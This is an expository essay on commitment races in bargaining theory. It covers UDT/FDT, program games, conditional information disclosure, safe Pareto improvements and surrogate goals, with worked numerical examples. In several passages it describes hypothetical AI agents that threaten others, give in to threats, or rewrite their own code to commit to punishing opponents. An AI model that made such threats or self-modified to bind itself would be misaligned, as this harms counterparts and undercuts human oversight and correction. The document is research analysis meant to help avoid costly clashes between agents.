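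If the responder refuses $1 from proposers who adapt but accepts it from those who have committed, a proposer who foresees this policy will commit, because he gets $9 by committing and $5 by adapting. An FDT responder therefore needs to know why he committed, which she can't tell from the offer. If he committed because he expected her to give in, a policy of refusing would have prevented it, but if he would have committed anyway, refusing only costs her $1.

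### The race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control the rest. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

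These agents give in to whatever commitments they have learned about by the time they choose, so "first" refers to the order in which they learn about each other, not necessarily to clock time. This can put a good predictor at a disadvantage. A driver who foresees that the other will have no steering wheel swerves, while a driver who never thought about it might have gone straight and won.

Suppose two agents must each decide, before learning anything about the other, whether to commit to demanding $9 of the $10. An agent that waits will give a committed one what it demands, and two agents that wait split the money evenly. If both commit, they get nothing. Let p be an agent's probability that the other commits. Then

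value of committing = $9 × (1 − p)

value of waiting = $1 × p + $5 × (1 − p)

Committing is better whenever p, the probability that the other agent commits, is below 80 percent. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to commit or wait, both will commit and get nothing, when they could have had $5 each by waiting. If each commits with a probability of 80 percent, neither can gain by changing its policy, and each gets $1.80 on average.

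Agents can end up in this position without meaning to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory and then change themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard accounts of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

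The two accounts often agree, but suppose that one of the agents dividing the $10 has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each agent $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $6.67 and the second $3.33, in proportion to the most each could use, which is $10 and $5. If each agent insists on the account that favors it, their demands add up to $11.67. Each believes that it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is bullying it.

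Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming could fall into it. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each of them gains by committing a little earlier, when it knows less. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he points out that they do happen, especially where there is no government, and that a program can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

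### What an updateless agent's prior leaves open

A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before its observations came in. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a lot of commitments at once, so an agent that adopts UDT to solve this problem is still entering the race to commit first.

The instruction to follow the best prior policy doesn't specify which policy that is, because the answer depends on the agent's prior beliefs about other agents' policies, and those policies may depend on what the other agents expect of it. In the $10 example, an updateless agent whose prior puts p at 70 percent commits, while one whose prior puts it at 90 percent waits, and both have applied UDT correctly. FDT doesn't specify the best policy either, because it takes the agent's probabilities and its graph of dependences as given.

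Agents that know they are running the same function can avoid the clash. If the function returns "commit", both get nothing, and if it returns "wait", both get $5, so they wait. Waiting can be better even if they aren't certain that they run the same function. Suppose an agent gives probability s to the other's running the same function, and otherwise thinks the other is equally likely to commit or wait. Committing is then worth $4.50 × (1 − s) and waiting $5 × s + $3 × (1 − s), so waiting is better when s is above about 23 percent. This is FDT's best reply to the problem, but it covers only agents that are alike. Two agents with different priors, or with different amounts of time to think, may not be running the same function.

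By 2023 Wei Dai, who had introduced the updateless step, was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai listed commitment races among several problems UDT had not solved. The obvious remedy is to be updateless about the results of one's own reasoning as well as about observations, but Dai noted that this had proved hard to make work.

In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that every agent faces a trade-off here. An agent that acts on what it learns about the other side can respond sensibly, but the other side can exploit this. For example, a driver who swerves whenever the other goes straight gives the other a reason to go straight. If the agent's act doesn't depend on what it learns, nobody can influence it this way, but it is left with a policy it chose when it knew very little. Thinking about the other side's incentives is also a way of learning about them, so an agent may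 be tempted to commit after a few seconds' thought. It can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but said that the trade-off remains, because the agent must still decide in advance which of its acts may depend on which facts, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. Soto's answer is convincing. In the $10 example, an updateless agent can safely find out that the other has committed, but its prior has already determined whether it will give in, and that prior may have been badly wrong.

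Researchers working on infra-Bayesian agents have sketched a different approach, in which an agent first demands the best result it could get and then gradually lowers its demand until agreement is possible. Two agents that lower their demands at about the same speed reach a split that wastes nothing. But an agent that lowers its demands more slowly can get a larger share, so each has a reason to be slow. If their speeds differ too much, they may lose the gains from agreement.

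### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent could try to stay out of the race to commit first by refusing all threats but considering ordinary offers on their merits. To do this, it has to tell threats from offers. One natural test is whether the other party would have made the same move if sure that the agent wouldn't give in. The blackmailer with a perfect forecast would not have started her program against a refuser, so her demand is a threat.

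By this test, both sides are making threats over the $10. A proposer who was sure that the responder would refuse less than $5 would have offered $5, so his offer of $1 is a threat. But a responder who was sure that the proposer would never raise his offer would have taken the $1, so her policy of refusing is also a threat. Each can accuse the other of blackmail and claim to be only resisting it. Deciding between them requires knowing what each was entitled to in the first place, and followers of the two bargaining solutions disagree about that.

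Such disagreements lose less money if the responder sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If he offers $1 and she accepts 55 percent of the time, he gets 0.55 × $9 = $4.95 on average, slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. She gets 55 cents on average from a committed proposer instead of nothing. If two agents disagree about what is fair, the one that considers $5 each fair can accept the other's demand for $6.67 about 74 percent of the time, so that they lose about a quarter of the money instead of all of it.

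This policy is much better than flat refusal when neither side can prove what is fair. But it deters only proposers who expected it. If a proposer has already committed because he mistakenly thought the responder would accept anything, both lose out 45 percent of the time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can easily resist influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its scheme would keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

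### Programs that read each other

Another remedy is to make each side's commitment depend on the other's, so that neither has to go first. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer may gain by committing himself to a conditional choice. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz adapted the idea for computer programs. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

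The simplest example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in such games, uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two players who submit the matching program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who deviated gets at most 1.

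*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that can read each other only in part. Each program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. If these probabilities reveal nothing, the players are playing the original game. In the experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and made cooperation more common in a simulation where successful programs spread.

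The same paper proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize is still an equilibrium when they submit programs. For instance, if both programs always defect, neither player gains by switching to a different one. In the game over the $10, it is also an equilibrium for one program to always demand $9 and the other to always give in. Conditional commitments therefore add good equilibria without removing the bad ones, and the players still have to coordinate on the same equilibrium.

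More commitment power can even do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that agents who can pay to simulate each other may cooperate if distrust was the only obstacle, but that simulation can also make new threats possible. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an informed party who advises another on what to do. In one example, the two parties' payoffs total 6 in every equilibrium when neither can commit to payments. If both commit at the same time, they can end up with a lower total, because each side's fixed payment scheme can make the other's alternatives less attractive.

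### Revealing private information

Programs that read each other's code can still fail to agree if one side knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that may go to war over a territory. The first country offers to split it without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak.

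Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the second country has an 80 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 20 percent chance if it is weak. The second country then accepts any offer of at least 70 if strong and 10 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the second is strong. Offering 70 leaves the first country with 30 for certain, while offering 10 gives it an expected 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 74. It therefore offers 10, and the second country fights if it is strong. In that case the first country expects only 10 from the war and the second expects 70, although both would have done better if the first had kept 25 and the second had received 75.

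The second country could avoid the war by letting in inspectors to confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defenses that the first country could attack, so the second country may prefer to keep them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses information only if the other side's program is committed to using it in an agreed way. They prove that with such programs, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include efficient ones, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

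The conditions are demanding because players must be able to verify what the others disclose and show that the code they have shared is the code that will run. They must also be able to share it without giving away the secrets it contains, perhaps by placing copies of themselves in a sealed environment that outputs only what each side has agreed to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are this transparent. They also leave open how players would settle on one outcome when several are efficient and arguably fair.

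### Making a clash less costly

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider the case where the players don't settle on the same outcome. In their Scheduling Game, two people's AI assistants each choose a time for a meeting, which takes place only if they pick the same slot.

| Slot both assistants pick | First person gets | Second person gets |
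|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first person thinks the second has probably submitted a program that asks for slot 2 but gives in to any program that always picks slot 1. If q is his probability that the other program will give in, insisting on slot 1 is worth 3 × q and accepting slot 2 is worth 1, so he insists if q is above one third. He therefore submits "always slot 1". The second person reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", so they never meet, even though each program could read the other's code.

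A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how both sides bargain that leaves neither worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term for cases where people have others bargain for them. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could instead accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Neither has to lower its demands or agree on what is fair.

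DiGiovanni and colleagues achieve this with programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default, which is whatever its owner would have submitted anyway. If both programs can renegotiate and their defaults would clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both, provided they propose the same one. If the proposals differ, they carry out their defaults. In the Scheduling Game, they could switch to slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

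Each program can make agreement more likely by listing several outcomes it would accept and varying the list according to the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by listing enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. The main assumption is that each player is certain the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for instance by withdrawing an outcome it would have preferred.

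The guarantee can be small. It is only 1 for each person in the Scheduling Game. In the $10 example, it is $1 for each agent if the only efficient splits are $9 and $1, $5 each, and $1 and $9, so a clash could still waste $8. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in games where interests partly conflict, some beliefs will always lead players to agree on nothing better than this minimum.

Making a clash less harmful may also encourage larger demands. Suppose the two agents dividing the $10 know in advance that they will get $1 each if both commit to demanding $9. If the other agent commits with probability p, committing is now worth $9 × (1 − p) + $1 × p, while waiting is still worth $5 × (1 − p) + $1 × p. Committing is better unless the other agent is certain to commit too. Both therefore commit and get $1 each, less than the $1.80 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing. Softening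 the clash is a safe improvement only if the agents keep their original strategies, so each has reason to ask whether the other would have demanded as much without it.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. An agent that fears blackmail adopts an extra goal of no real importance, such as protecting a worthless token, and takes threats against the token as seriously as threats against what it really values. A blackmailer who carries out her threat then destroys only the token. This works only if the agent gives in to threats against the token as often as it would have given in to the original threats, because otherwise the blackmailer will go back to making the original ones. Unlike a policy of refusal,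 a surrogate goal doesn't reduce what the blackmailer can extract.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe improvements that rely on commitments the other side can check only afterward. For some kinds of game, they find efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard for others, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

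Timing is also a problem, because an agent that has already bound itself to carry out its demand can't agree to renegotiate later. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan to test whether language models reason or act in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.
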